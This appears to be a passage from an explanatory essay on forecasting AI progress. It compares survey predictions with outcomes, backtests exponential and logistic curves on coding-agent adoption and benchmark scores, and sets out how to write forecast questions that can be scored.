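Todd checked the forecasts of a different project, the LEAP panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting world events) and the public. Most participants expected an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but models scored 94% in September.

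Todd concludes that superforecasters underestimated progress most and that experts did better. The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, slightly overestimated it. He suggests that when these leaders predicted something within six months, a reader would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months.

However, Todd's method is more likely to find forecasts too low than too high, because he published in October and many of the questions concern the end of December. A forecast of $90 billion is already wrong once revenue reaches $100 billion, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. Todd's own median of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies may prove too high. The 2025 survey avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline. Its respondents also underestimated revenue.

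The longest-range forecasts were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect little visible effect on national output or employment by now.

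### Testing a curve before trusting it

Forecasters can check how well a method works by backtesting it. They fit a curve to the early data only, predict the later data and compare the prediction with what happened. A curve fitted to the whole series will nearly always look good, because it is being judged on the same data used to fit it.

Robbes and colleagues' conservative estimate of the share of established GitHub projects with coding agents rose from 15.85% at the end of October 2025 to 22.20% on 21 February 2026. An exponential curve and two logistic curves all pass exactly through those two points. The next count, in early April, was 26.46%.

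| Curve | Early April 2026 | February 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 25.2% | 66% | 196% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 25.0% | 52% | 81% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 40% | 24.5% | 36% | 40% |

The three predictions for April were within 0.7 percentage points of one another, and all were slightly low. The exponential came closest, but it reaches an impossible 196% two years after the last point used to fit it, when the two logistic curves are 41 percentage points apart. A six-week backtest can't show which curve is best because their predictions differ by less than the likely error in the counts. A forecaster would need a backtest about as long as the forecast, or outside evidence of a ceiling, such as a survey of projects that ban agents.

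A logistic curve is also the better starting point for benchmark scores, because they can't exceed 100%. Todd says he long failed to see that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. But a logistic curve can still give a bad forecast. One drawn through FrontierMath scores of 24% at the end of 2024 and 40.7% a year later gives about 55% for September 2026, when models scored 94%.

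If the growth rate has changed before, the forecast interval should allow for it to change again. One simple way to do this is to apply each rate seen so far. Starting from 40 hours in August 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 130 hours a year later, and a 3.7-month doubling time gives about 380. The interval should be wider than this range, because growth could be slower than the old rate or faster than the recent one.

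A more detailed model is still uncertain if it depends on one poorly known number. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra's earlier, elaborate model of AI timelines came close on spending and the price of computing power. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200%. Over five years, the higher rate produces a 243-fold gain instead of about a fourfold one.

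### Questions that can be scored

To be scorable, a forecast must specify the quantity, the data source and the date before anyone knows the answer. Gartner's 40% forecast could have covered a named list of 500 business applications. An application would count if, on 31 December 2026, its standard version let a customer assign a task that the software completed by choosing and making at least three tool calls. Two people could check each application separately and publish their disagreements.

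The question also needs a rule for what happens if its source changes. The 2025 survey included persuasion among OpenAI's risk ratings, but OpenAI removed that category in April, so there was no rating to resolve the forecasts against. METR's change of task suite would cause the same problem for a question about time horizons, unless the question specified a particular version or the newest one.

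Forecasters' answers must be reported just as carefully. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the panel's organisers had described answers about several future scenarios as probabilities, although the organisers had not asked for probabilities. For instance, a prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning. The organisers corrected the report.

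Forecasts need separate questions about use and attention. In the 2025 survey, some respondents expected public concern to jump as AI affected jobs and its risks became better known. Revenue grew far faster than they expected, but concern barely changed. A forecaster could ask what share of Robbes and colleagues' established projects will show traces of agents in December 2027 and, separately, how many people will search for "AI agent" that month. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* has separate questions on revenue, uplift and public opinion, which resolve at the end of December 2026.
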